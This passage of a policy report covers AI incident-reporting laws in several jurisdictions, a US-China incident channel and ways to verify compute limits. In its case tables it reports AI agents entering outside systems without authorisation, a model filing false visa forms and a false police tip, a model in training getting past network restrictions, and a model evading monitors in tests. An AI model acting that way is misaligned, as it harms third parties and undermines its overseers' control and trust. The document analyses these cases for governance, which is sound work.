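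Trump called the accord "morally binding", according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*. The law firm Crowell & Moring, in *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), describes it as a light regulatory approach, adopted amid mounting calls for stricter rules. The accord creates no legal duties, so the government can't use it to fine a company that misses a date, chooses a lenient auditor or ignores the auditor's findings. The company frameworks also give outsiders no power to stop OpenAI's chief executive from accepting a risk or Anthropic from issuing another version of its policy. The accord's signatories left open the possibility of eventually writing its measures into law.

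## National and state laws that require monitoring

Company policies and the White House accord leave developers largely free to decide what they tell governments, but several laws now require them to report certain facts and allow authorities to fine those that don't. Most of these laws are too new to have produced much evidence. The United States tried an early version in 2023 and abandoned it within 15 months.

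### Reporting compute to Washington, 2023 to 2025

President Biden's Executive Order 14110, issued in October 2023, required companies to tell the federal government when they were training or planning to train a very large model. They also had to report how they protected its weights and how it performed in tests for dangerous abilities. The order covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, or 10²³ FLOP if the training data was mainly biological sequences, such as DNA.

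Owners of large computing clusters also had to report them. The threshold was a peak speed of 10²⁰ FLOP per second, equivalent to 100,000 chips with a peak speed of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second each. The government would have learned about some of the hardware before anyone trained a model on it, which was close to the advance notice the Ada Lovelace Institute had wanted in Britain.

In September 2024, the Commerce Department proposed quarterly reports. President Trump revoked the executive order behind the proposal on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, before the department had finalized it. Monitoring requires collecting the same data over many years, and an executive order is a weak basis for that because a new president can cancel it in a day, while repealing a statute takes a vote of the legislature.

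### The main reporting rules

With no federal requirement, states have written their own. California Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in 2024 and signed SB 53 a year later. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* describes the law as the first state statute specifically on frontier AI safety and transparency, and reports that Newsom called it a blueprint for other states. New York's RAISE Act has a similar design and takes effect on 1 January 2027.

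The table compares these laws with the rules in the EU and China, and with two schemes that governments have announced but not yet put into law.

| Rules | Who reports | What they report | Deadline | Recipient | What the public sees | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Developers of models above 10²⁶ FLOP | Critical safety incidents | 15 days; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES); police or another suitable authority in the 24-hour cases | Anonymised yearly summary | Up to $1 million per violation, for developers with revenue above $500 million |
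| New York, RAISE Act | Frontier developers | Safety incidents | 72 hours | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Yearly report | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for repeat violations |
| EU, AI Act and Code of Practice | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, presumed above 10²⁵ FLOP | Serious incidents | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the Code | The European Commission's AI Office | No routine publication | Up to 3% of world turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
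| China, cyber incident rules | Network operators | Cyber incidents above a set severity | 1 hour for critical infrastructure, 4 hours for most others | Cyberspace authorities, and police for critical infrastructure | No routine publication | Set by existing cyber security laws |
| US, Super Intelligence Force | AI companies | "Rogue" behaviour | Immediately | Still being designed | Undecided | Unspecified |
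| Australia, plan of November 2026 | "Frontier AI" companies | Incidents, not yet defined | "Rapidly" | Australian government | Undecided | "Significant penalties" |

California's law defines four kinds of critical safety incident:

1. Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, changes them or steals them, and this results in death or injury.
2. A catastrophic risk comes about and does harm. A catastrophic risk is one of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident in which a model helps to make a weapon of mass destruction, commits a serious crime or cyber attack without human supervision, or evades control.
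3. A developer loses control of a model and somebody dies or suffers an injury.
4. A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. This doesn't count if it happens in a test designed to provoke such behaviour.

A report can be short. It gives the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies, a plain description, and whether it involved internal use of the model. Members of the public can use the same confidential portal, according to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*, so both the victim of an attack and the developer could file a report.

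Large developers must also send Cal OES summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. This is the only rule in the table that regularly gives a government information about unreleased models before anything has gone wrong. The summaries are due every three months, but a developer can choose "another reasonable schedule" if it tells Cal OES in writing. The agency receives a summary of the company's own assessment, not the underlying test results, so it would have trouble spotting the kind of weak argument that METR found in Anthropic's risk report.

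Illinois's SB 315 provides for annual audits, but California's law does not. An auditor can ask whether a developer searched its logs at all. Incident reports can't show this, because a developer that never searches its logs has nothing to report.

The EU's threshold is a tenth of California's. The earlier example model, with 500 billion parameters and 30 trillion training tokens, needed 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so EU regulators would presume it to pose systemic risk, while California would not treat it as a frontier model. A provider has to notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the EU threshold, or of learning that it will. Public estimates of training compute for recent closed models are scarce, so regulators mostly depend on developers to report whether their models exceed the thresholds.

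Under the AI Act, a serious incident is one that directly or indirectly leads to any of these:

- death or serious harm to someone's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU duties that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

The Code of Practice, which companies can sign to show that they comply with the Act, sets the deadlines for reporting incidents. A developer has two days to report a disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cyber security breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm. It must then send updates at least every four weeks until the incident is over, and a final report within 60 days after it ends. The Act's definition of a serious incident doesn't mention cyber security breaches, so it is unclear whether a developer must report a breach that did little damage.

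China's deadlines are the shortest, but its cyber incident rules cover networks in general, not AI models specifically. They mainly apply to the organisation whose network has failed or been attacked. They would have done little in the 2026 cases, because several victims didn't know that anything had happened. China has separate rules for generative AI services, human-like chatbots, agents and the labelling of AI-made content.

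Most countries have nothing comparable. In *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2026) and their team rated 24 countries on 22 indicators, using public information up to 31 August 2026. They did the work for the World Internet Conference, an international organisation based in Beijing. Sixteen countries had fairly stable arrangements for watching for signs of risk, but only six had them for reporting incidents and sharing near misses.

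These ratings involve judgement, and a country with a good law could score well without ever receiving a report. The number of countries also matters less than which ones they are. Six would be enough if they included every country with a frontier developer, although countries whose systems those developers' agents might attack would still want to be told about it.

### The Super Intelligence Force

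The US government's approach since 2025 has mostly been voluntary. The White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), on an executive order of June 2026, is mainly about defending government computers. The order also set up a framework for the government to work with developers of advanced AI. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Trump EO Starts the Next Phase of AI Cybersecurity Policy* describes this framework as voluntary and distinct from a regulatory regime.

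Axios' *Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines* (2026) reported in September that this framework had no process for companies to publicly report real-world incidents caused by unreleased models. The Hugging Face attack had exposed this gap. The White House also planned to keep the framework secret, and the companies that had seen a draft were relying largely on memory. Companies can't reliably follow rules from memory, and outsiders can't tell whether they have followed secret ones.

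Trump created the Super Intelligence Force at the beginning of October. Its first action responded to false visa applications that one of Anthropic's models had submitted. According to *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026), the task force told AI companies to report rogue behaviour and correct it immediately, a rare attempt by this administration to exert more power over them. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the task force's leaders warned that "delayed notification" would "not be tolerated".

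The task force probably could not punish a company that ignored the warning, because it has no statutory authority, according to *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* (Stan, 2026). Its influence comes from its members, who include the heads of national intelligence and of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), and from agencies that can enforce existing law. The Justice Department has set up its own task force to coordinate civil and criminal cases involving AI, according to The National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026). But existing law may not apply, because hacking offences generally require somebody to have intended the access, and nobody at OpenAI seems to have intended an agent to enter Medicare's portal.

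The task force adopted its charter on 15 October and had 120 days, until 12 February 2027, to settle how the government should handle AI. It discussed no new laws at its first meeting. Emil Michael, the defence official designing the reporting process, is supposed to give the government early warning of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks. On 12 November he described progress on national standards for reporting safety incidents, according to Channel NewsAsia (CNA). CNA reported that the dates set on 3 December were for the White House accord's controls and audits.

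Michael prefers a framework to legislation. In early November he promised that the task force would soon publish a list of the laws that already apply to AI laboratories, and warned that without a clear framework "535 legislators" might write a law that killed the industry (The Straits Times' *US Pentagon chief tech officer says government will detail laws*). Senator Jerry Moran has proposed the AI Incident Reporting Act, which would supply the legal duty that the task force lacks and give frontier developers seven days to make an initial report.

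By mid-November, the task force had shifted its emphasis from threats to incentives, asking agencies to limit liability for cyber incidents for a year. Shorouk News reports that this period could be extended, and that officials thought agencies' standards for deciding on enforcement might be outdated and discourage companies from sharing information. Accounts differ on whether the relief is meant for AI developers or for victims of AI attacks.

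The officials' request has limited force, whichever companies they had in mind, because an agency's decision not to bring a case doesn't stop a victim from suing or a state from enforcing its own law. Companies also had reason to worry about the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which legally protects companies that monitor their networks for threats, because it was due to expire in December 2026.

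### Australia's plan

Australia announced on 10 November 2026 that it would turn its response to the Medicare breach into law. Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026), a law firm's summary, lists six duties for frontier AI companies that want to operate in the country. They must:

- keep security controls in place throughout development and use
- identify and manage serious risks
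- allow independent evaluation of their models
- notify the government rapidly of incidents
- publish safety and security frameworks
- adapt to updated standards as the technology changes

A new regulator would enforce these duties, with technical help from Australia's AI Safety Institute. The plan goes further than California's law by requiring independent evaluation, and further than the White House accord by including penalties. But the government hasn't published a bill or a starting date, or defined "frontier company", "reportable incident" or "rapidly". Those definitions will determine whether the law would apply to another Medicare breach.

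On the same day, the government released 18 recommendations from its review of the breach and accepted all of them. One is to consider requiring reports, with deadlines, of misaligned behaviour and of cyber incidents caused by agents. Such a rule would cover an agent that exceeded its instructions even if the damage was minor, as in the Medicare case.

Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* describes another recommendation, which is to consider a "failure to prevent" offence. A company would commit this offence if its model engaged in harmful conduct and the company had not taken reasonable steps to prevent the harm. This would avoid the problem with ordinary hacking offences, which require prosecutors to show that someone intended the break-in.

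The offence could also make companies more reluctant to report. The review therefore recommends exploring limits on how authorities can use what a company discloses, and a parliamentary committee made a similar recommendation in October. The ministers' announcement doesn't mention such limits. If parliament creates the offence without them, a developer that finds a breach nobody else has noticed will have a strong reason not to report it.

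### Would these laws have covered the cases of 2026?

California's and the EU's definitions fit the known cases of 2026 badly, although both look strict. The last two columns of this table compare California's 15-day deadline, if the law had applied, with what happened.

| Case | Critical safety incident in California? | Serious incident in the EU? | Developer discovered it | 15 days would have ended | First notice |
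|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents at Hugging Face | No, according to state officials | Probably, as a serious cyber security breach under the Code | 20 July | 4 August | 16 July, by the victim |
| OpenAI agent in the Medicare portal | No; nobody was hurt | Doubtful; minor effects, outside the EU | By 12 August | 27 August at the latest | 10 September |
| Anthropic models at three organisations | Probably not | Possibly, as cyber security breaches | About 23 July | About 7 August | 30 July, in public |
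| Claude's visa forms | No | No | Late September | Mid-October | 8 October |
| Claude's false police tip | No | No | 28 September | 13 October | 7 October |

Three of California's four categories require harm, and none of these cases led to a known death or injury or came close to $1 billion in damage. The fourth requires a model to deceive its own developer. Claude's false tip doesn't qualify because it deceived, or might have deceived, the Philadelphia police instead. Claude Haiku 4.5 is also a small model, so it may fall below the compute threshold.

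The event of 20 September, when a model in training got past OpenAI's network restrictions, may be the closest match to the fourth category. OpenAI considered it serious enough to stop training its most capable models. But getting around a filter isn't necessarily deception, and the company would also have to conclude that the event showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe. If it did, its report would have been due on 5 October. GPT-6 Astra's success at evading monitors when testers told it to would not count, because tests designed to provoke such behaviour are exempt.

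That exception is reasonable, since developers would otherwise have to report every successful safety test, but it is narrow. A test of hacking ability isn't designed to make a model deceive its developer, so if the model does so during the test, the developer could still have to report it.

The EU's five-day deadline for reporting cyber security breaches would have made more difference. Under the Code, the five days begin when a developer becomes aware that its model was involved. OpenAI would have had until 25 July to report the attack on Hugging Face, and it did notify the EU authorities. Anthropic would have had until about 28 July to report its three breaches, two days before it announced them. If the Medicare breach had counted, its deadline would have been 17 August, 24 days before OpenAI's email to Australia.

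Even then, OpenAI would have reported a breach in Australia to Brussels or, under California's rules, to Cal OES in confidence, rather than to Australia. Neither set of rules guarantees that the report reaches the country whose computers an agent has entered. The Straits Times' *Australia to adopt ‘mandatory’ AI safeguards* (2026) notes that OpenAI eventually used an inbox that officials check only once a day. A law for this kind of incident should therefore require notice to the victim as well as the regulator, and governments should give developers an address that staff monitor.

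The word "discover" is also a problem because a developer could argue that it hasn't discovered an incident until it has finished investigating, in which case the deadline would hardly constrain it. OpenAI spent about four weeks validating the facts of the Medicare breach before it told Australia. Lawmakers can avoid this problem by starting the reporting period when staff have reasonable grounds to believe an incident occurred, and letting developers correct their reports later.

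A US defence proposal, described by the law firm Wiley in *New AI Incident Reporting Framework Proposed for DOD*, defines incidents more widely. It would apply to the Department of Defense's own systems and contractors, and its definition includes any event in which an AI system "operates outside approved guardrails" or could foreseeably cause unintended harm. Applied to frontier developers, this would probably cover all five cases in the table. It might also cover many of the actions that Anthropic's internal monitor blocked in August 2026, an average of nearly 700 a day. A workable rule would need a definition in between, such as any uninstructed action that reaches a system or person outside the developer. That would cover the five cases but exclude actions that a monitor stopped inside the company.

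### How evidence can change the rules

Lawmakers knew that these definitions would age, so several of the laws provide for revision.

California's Department of Technology must assess new evidence every year, starting by 1 January 2027, and recommend whether the legislature should update the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer. It must consider whether a company could tell before training that the law would apply to it, and whether outsiders could check this. The yearly review does not have to cover the definition of "critical safety incident", although the cases of 2026 suggest that this definition needs the most attention.

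Once a year is about the right pace for reviewing the compute threshold. If algorithmic efficiency triples each year, a developer that needs 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train a model today could train an equally capable one next year and stay below California's threshold.

As hardware and algorithms improve, the European Commission can amend the AI Act's 10²⁵ compute threshold and add benchmarks and other indicators without a new law, though the European Parliament and the member states can object. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk if its abilities or reach justify it.

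The first full review of the AI Act is due by August 2029, with later ones every four years. In the three years before that date, time horizons would grow about 500-fold if they kept doubling every four months, or about 35-fold if they doubled every seven months. The Commission's power to amend thresholds is therefore much more useful for long-term governance than the scheduled review.

None of these revisions seems to have relied on mandatory incident reports so far. California Agency Reports' *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code* lists Cal OES's first annual report on critical safety incidents as due on 1 January 2027, the same day as the Department of Technology's first recommendations. Unless Cal OES shares its findings early, the department will have to write its first review without them. New York's law isn't yet in force.

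The first Californian report could also be nearly empty, since none of the best-known cases of 2026 clearly met the definition of a reportable incident. Legislators should not be reassured if it is. By one count, developers disclosed roughly 30 unauthorised actions between July and October. If Cal OES received no reports about any of them, the most likely explanation would be that the definition is too narrow. Officials could check this each year with little effort by comparing the reports they received with the incidents that became public in other ways.

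Evidence has already changed policy through a less regular process. Australia's plan, the October guidance from US agencies and the task force's demand for immediate reports all followed incidents that developers or victims had disclosed. Australia comes closest to revising policy based on official evidence, because a government review investigated the breach before ministers announced their plan. But the government has published only the review's recommendations, and Prime Minister Albanese suggested this was for national security reasons, so outsiders can't check whether the recommendations follow from the evidence.

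A single vivid case can be a poor basis for a law. A legislature that knew only about the Medicare breach might write rules about government websites and overlook agents that spend money or alter research. Regular reports would show which failures recur, but only if the definition of a reportable incident is broad enough to include them.

### Burden, overlap, secrecy and staff

Thewide complaint that reporting laws burden companies is hard to believe for the largest developers. California's incident form is short, and the state's penalties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in revenue. Searching billions of test runs for incidents costs much more than reporting them, but none of these reporting duties clearly requires a search. Requiring one would be expensive for companies, but it would also address the delay that mattered most in several of the 2026 cases. Smaller developers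 have a better argument against the burden, which lawmakers can address by basing the duty to search on revenue or the number of agents a company runs.

A more serious complaint is that the reporting requirements overlap. One attack by an AI agent could require reports to New York within 72 hours, to the EU within five days and to California within 15 days, and perhaps to the US federal and Australian governments as well. Each would ask a different question, and the company's engineers would have to answer them while trying to contain the attack.

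California's partial solution is to let Cal OES designate a federal reporting rule that is at least as strict as the state's. A developer that follows the designated rule also satisfies California's duty to report incidents. No such federal rule exists yet. The Moran bill might provide one, but its effect would depend on how the final text defines an incident.

The federal government could also reduce the overlap by getting rid of the state laws. The Justice Department's new task force has absorbed one created in January 2026 to challenge state AI laws in court. If a challenge succeeded before Congress passed a reporting law, the United States would lose its strongest reporting duties on frontier developers and could only ask them to report. It would be safer to keep the state duties until a federal one replaces them.

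Developers worry that their incident reports will reveal trade secrets or teach attackers how to exploit a flaw, while researchers worry that they will learn nothing if reports are kept confidential. California's law leans towards the developers. It exempts incident reports from the state's public records law and requires the yearly summary to be anonymous. But there are so few frontier developers that a summary detailed enough to be useful might identify the company anyway. For example, "agents attacked a platform for sharing AI models" could have described only one event in 2026.

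Delaying publication would often work better than anonymity. A regulator could publish a full account once the developer had fixed the flaw and victims had secured their systems, leaving out only the details that would help someone repeat the attack. Victims should get those details immediately.

Agencies may also lack people who understand the reports. Cal OES, an emergency management agency, has a cyber security centre but little experience examining frontier models. Information Age reports that the Australian Computer Society, which represents technology workers, called on its government to set clear requirements for the people who test high-risk models and investigate serious incidents. "Where are those people in the plan?" asked its chief executive, Prins Ralson. Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh's comparison suggests the shortage is widespread, since fewer than 40% of the countries had fairly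 stable arrangements for adversarial testing and safety audits.

A small staff can be enough to read reports, and Mulani and Whittlestone's British scheme needed only three people. A team that small could notice a missing answer or a worrying trend, but it couldn't rerun a developer's tests or search its logs. To do either, a regulator would need to hire many more specialists, borrow them from a public testing institute, or rely on auditors it had approved and the developer hadn't chosen.

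## Shared assessments, incident channels and verification between states

A government can demand reports only from companies subject to its laws, but an AI agent running in one country can break into computers in another. States can cooperate on monitoring to agree on the facts about AI, warn each other of incidents, and check that everyone is keeping an agreement. Experts can settle many of the facts from published research, but a warning may contain details that a company or government would rather hide, and a compliance check could mean letting a rival's inspectors into a data centre.

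### Agreeing on the facts

The International AI Safety Report reviews research on what general-purpose AI can do, what risks it poses and how people might reduce them. Thirty countries commissioned it at a summit at Bletchley Park, England, in 2023, and the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio leads it. Governments nominate an advisory panel, but the writers have the final say over the content, and they describe the evidence without recommending policies. They published the first edition in January 2025, a shorter update that October and a second edition in February 2026. The US government withheld its support from the second edition.

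The United Nations has a similar body with a wider mandate from governments. In August 2025, the General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, whose 40 members serve three-year terms and don't represent their countries. The Secretary-General proposes candidates after an open call, and the Assembly appoints them. No more than two candidates may share a nationality or an employer. The Assembly appointed the first members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against.

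The panel's main task is to write a yearly summary report for the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a UN meeting planned for Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027. Its reports must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive". For example, the panel could conclude that a test fails to detect deceptive models, but it couldn't recommend that governments ban the models that pass the test. It also can't consider military uses of AI.

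The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) gives governments more control than the AI report does. Scientists write the IPCC's long reports, but government delegates approve each summary for policymakers line by line, by consensus. A government that has approved a sentence can't easily dispute it later. Under these rules, the United States could have held up the AI report's second edition instead of only declining to support it.

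Line-by-line approval is probably too slow for most AI findings. A full cycle of IPCC reports takes at least five years, and if time horizons kept doubling every four months, they would double 15 times in five years. Governments could instead approve the parts that change slowly, such as definitions and testing methods, and let scientists publish new results without seeking approval.

The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that protects the ozone layer, shows how assessments can lead to changes in binding rules. Its members must review their controls at least every four years, after expert panels have reported on the science, the environmental effects, and the available technology and its cost. Members can tighten the schedule for a chemical already under control by consensus or, failing that, by a two-thirds vote, and the change binds all of them without further ratification. Adding a new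 chemical requires an amendment, which countries must ratify. The original treaty required countries to halve their use of CFCs, the main ozone-destroying gases. In 1990 the members agreed to phase out CFCs by 2000, and in 1992 they brought the deadline for wealthy countries forward to 1996.

An AI treaty could treat its compute threshold in the same way and require ratification only for new kinds of restriction. No such treaty exists, so the International AI Safety Report and the UN panel have no rules to inform. Training compute is also a harder quantity to work with than tonnes of CFCs, because the same amount of compute produces a more capable model each year, while a tonne of CFCs does about as much damage today as it did in 1987.

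### Warning other countries

In February 2025, the OECD published a common reporting framework for AI incidents. Its 29 criteria cover details such as what happened, how severe the harm was and what kind of system was involved. If several countries asked for the same basic facts, officials could more easily see that two reports described the same attack, and the developer would have less paperwork during an emergency. But the framework is voluntary and doesn't oblige anyone to send a report abroad.

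At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, countries agreed to form a network of government AI institutes. Its members include the United States, Britain, Japan, Singapore and the EU, but not China. In July 2025 they ran a joint exercise on testing AI agents, particularly for leaks of sensitive information and cyber security problems. In December the network became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain's AI Security Institute as coordinator. Joint tests don't provide an emergency service, but they help because a warning about a dangerous ability is more useful if the recipient can check for that ability by the same method.

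Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh also found that the countries they compared had particularly clear gaps in emergency response, in improving safeguards after an incident, and in exchanging information and holding exercises across borders.

The rules for reporting nuclear accidents offer a simple model for a duty to warn. When the Chernobyl reactor exploded on 26 April 1986, the Soviet government did not announce it publicly until two days later, after workers at a Swedish power station had detected the fallout. By September, countries had adopted a convention that requires a state to notify other countries that might be affected by a release of radiation, and to tell them when, where and how it happened.

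An AI version could require a government to give notice whenever it learns that an agent run from its territory has entered a system in another country. This would be harder to enforce, because Sweden's instruments detected the Chernobyl fallout without Soviet help, while several of the organisations that AI agents affected in 2026 had noticed nothing.

### The channel between the United States and China

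American and Chinese leaders discussed the dangers of AI at a summit in Woodside, California, in 2023, and their officials continued the talks in Switzerland the next year. The Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026) reports that the Chinese delegates dismissed American worries about runaway AI as academic and turned to US export controls. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, told the newspaper that Chinese officials naturally view any American proposal to limit a capability as a trap. The two countries still agreed in November 2024 to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons. Talks about an emergency channel resumed in 2026, after Anthropic's Mythos model alarmed both governments.

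On 20 September 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed an AI incident alert system to Chinese officials in New York. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the proposal left out chip export controls. China's Commerce Ministry announced that Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng also held a first dialogue on AI as part of their trade negotiations.

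After a summit in Washington later that week, both governments announced a channel for AI incidents and further talks. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two statements, which are nearly identical, but the White House wrote "SI", for super intelligence, where Beijing wrote "AI". *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that the White House said the next exchange would take place by November.

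The announcements didn't say what would count as an incident. An investor quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* asked whether it would mean a stolen model, a break-in that used AI or a market crash. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a consultant on China and technology, suggested that an agent's unauthorised access to websites in either country would be a likely trigger. In the same article, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a US think tank, expected the two sides to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital. If an American agent had done to a Chinese health portal what OpenAI's agent did to Medicare's, a warning would have been required under Triolo's threshold but probably not under Chan's.

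Triolo added that each government would first have to require its own companies to report serious incidents. Even if Washington had such a rule, it couldn't have warned anyone about the Medicare breach until OpenAI found it.

华尔街见闻's *玉渊谭天：中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a commentary by a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster, went further. It argued that the two countries should agree on which events to report, how soon, what information to share, and what happens if a government fails to report. They would also need a common scale of risk, since they can't coordinate a response to a "major risk" if they disagree about what counts as one.

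A warning also has to be believable. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted in The Straits Times, pointed out that if American or Chinese AI agents got into the other country's critical infrastructure, it is unclear how either government would show that the attack wasn't deliberate. A government that had ordered an attack would also claim that it was an accident. To be convincing, a government whose agent had acted by accident would probably have to send the agent's instructions and logs, which might expose secrets about the model or the test. The governments could reduce this problem by agreeing beforehand on a small set of records to preserve and share.

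On 17 November, EconoTimes reported that public statements still left out who would staff the channel and what would follow an alert. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen two days later, and the channel's details were on the agenda, according to Jornal do Comércio's *Xi pede cooperação dos EUA para manter IA sob controle humano* (2026). The outcome that became public was about military AI. In The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, Bessent described an agreement that no major military operation should start without human involvement.

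China's account was vaguer. Its foreign ministry mentioned preventing safety risks and keeping AI under human control but no specific limits on military systems, according to Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*. The same article asks whether approval of a whole operation would be enough or a commander would have to confirm each strike. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. Monitoring would be very difficult because an outsider who sees a missile strike can't tell whether an officer considered the order carefully, approved it in two seconds or never saw it.

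The leaders' views on wider rules are also unclear. Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* cites a Fox News report that Trump said both of them wanted AI regulations, but a Jornal do Comércio headline says he rejected worldwide regulation. He may have meant that each country should write its own rules.

The follow-up dialogue was due on 27 November, according to the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網. Neither government appears to have published any result from it, so the only known result so far is the agreement to create the channel. Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official quoted by VOA, thought September's modest results might already be close to the most that relations between the two countries allow.

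China has also agreed to an AI dialogue with Australia, according to 聯合新聞網's *大陸澳洲共建AI對話機制 將針對安全、治理和應用交換意見*. Countries without a frontier developer have an interest in such talks because another country's AI agents may reach their computers.

### What an agreement to slow AI would have to detect

Chan told The Straits Times that an arms control treaty for AI was "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". If states did negotiate one, they might cap the compute for a single training run or limit how fast each country's total computing power grows. Inspectors would then have to look for several kinds of violation:

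- a large training run that nobody declared
- a declared run that used more compute than the developer stated
- a run that a developer split between sites or disguised as work for customers
- AI agents doing AI research on a large scale, which could speed up progress without a large training run

They could draw on four kinds of evidence, each with a rough counterpart in nuclear arms control:

| Evidence | Nuclear counterpart | What it could show | What it could miss |
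|---|---|---|---|
| Chip records | Accounts of uranium and plutonium | Who has enough chips for a large run | Smuggled chips, and how owners use the rest |
| Satellite images and power use | Stations that detect test explosions | Large undeclared sites | Small sites, and the purpose of large ones |
| Data-centre inspections | Visits, cameras and seals at nuclear plants | Whether the equipment matches the declaration | Sites that inspectors don't know about |
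| Declared training runs | Declarations of a plant's activities | Whether a particular run stayed within the limit | Runs that nobody declared |

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries don't divert nuclear material to weapons. Its inspectors compare what a plant's records say it should hold with what they find there:

missing material = opening stock + deliveries − removals − closing stock

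The same calculation would work for chips. Suppose a country starts the year with 2 million AI chips, buys 500,000, exports 50,000 and scraps 100,000. It should have 2.35 million left. If inspectors can account for only 2.3 million, 50,000 are missing. That is only about 2% of the expected total, but at 10¹⁵ FLOP per second each and 40% utilisation, those chips could perform about 1.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 90 days, enough to exceed California's threshold for a frontier model. They would need about 19 months to reach 10²⁷ FLOP.

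Inspectors wouldn't have to examine every chip to find such a gap. If 2% of the chips on an owner's list were missing and inspectors asked to see 150 of them at random, the chance that at least one would be missing is:

1 − 0.98¹⁵⁰ ≈ 95%

Spot checks can't reveal chips that aren't on the list. The Straits Times' *China's Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga* cites estimates by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, that rented data centres abroad would supply nearly a third of China's advanced computing power by the end of 2027, and smuggled chips another 7%. The institute made these estimates before the United States tightened its rules in November 2026. Inspectors who counted chips inside China would miss the rented ones, so they would also need records from cloud companies in third countries. A list based on export licences would omit the smuggled chips.

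IAEA inspections had the same weakness in Iraq, which pursued a secret weapons programme in the 1980s while inspectors checked the material it had declared. After the programme came to light in 1991, the agency drew up an additional agreement that gives inspectors wider access, including to undeclared sites.

Counting chips doesn't show what they are doing. In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit proposed a way to check declared training runs:

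1. While a chip is working, it occasionally stores a fingerprint of the model weights in its memory. A fingerprint is a short code that changes if the weights change and doesn't reveal them.
2. The developer keeps a record of the training run, including the data and intermediate versions of the model.
3. Inspectors collect the fingerprints from a random sample of chips and check that each one matches a version in the record.
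4. They repeat small parts of the training to check that the record is genuine.

If a fingerprint matches nothing in the record, the chip was probably doing undeclared work. The scheme requires chips whose owners can't tamper with the fingerprinting, so it would be hard to apply to the millions of chips already in use.

The "Pacing the Frontier" letter of July 2026 asked for tools of this kind. The history of nuclear test bans is a good argument for building them before an agreement exists. An international group of scientists began developing a system for exchanging seismic data in 1976, two decades before countries signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. The treaty still hasn't come into force, but its network of about 300 stations and laboratories detected all six of North Korea's nuclear tests.

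States are also more willing to ban activities they can detect. In 1963, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union banned nuclear tests everywhere except underground. They left out underground tests largely because they couldn't agree on the inspections needed to distinguish them from earthquakes. An AI agreement might similarly begin with the largest data centres, which outsiders can already see, and leave smaller ones for later.

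### Where the nuclear comparison fails

A nuclear explosion sends shock waves around the world, while a training run produces little outside the building except heat and a demand for electricity. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025), a review of 43 works, describes critics who make a similar point about comparing AI to nuclear technology. They also object that AI has uses throughout the economy and that private companies do much of the research. Hatz replies that even where the comparison fails, it can help people see which nuclear methods won't work for AI.

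One such difference is that models are easy to copy. A country that hands over a kilogram of plutonium no longer has it, but a developer can copy a model's weights onto a few storage drives and still run the original. Inspectors could seal the data centre that trained a forbidden model while copies remained elsewhere. Preventing the training of a new model is therefore much easier than recovering every copy of an existing one.

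Another difficulty is that the chips needed to run a model are widespread. In Ansari's example, an ability that needs 10²⁶ FLOP of training in one design might need only 10²⁴ in another that does more computing when it answers. A treaty that capped only training would miss the second design. Ansari also examined 20 ways to monitor, verify or control how people run models. Companies already use the underlying technology for 15 of them, but none would be adequate against a technically advanced state that ran the model itself and wanted to cheat.

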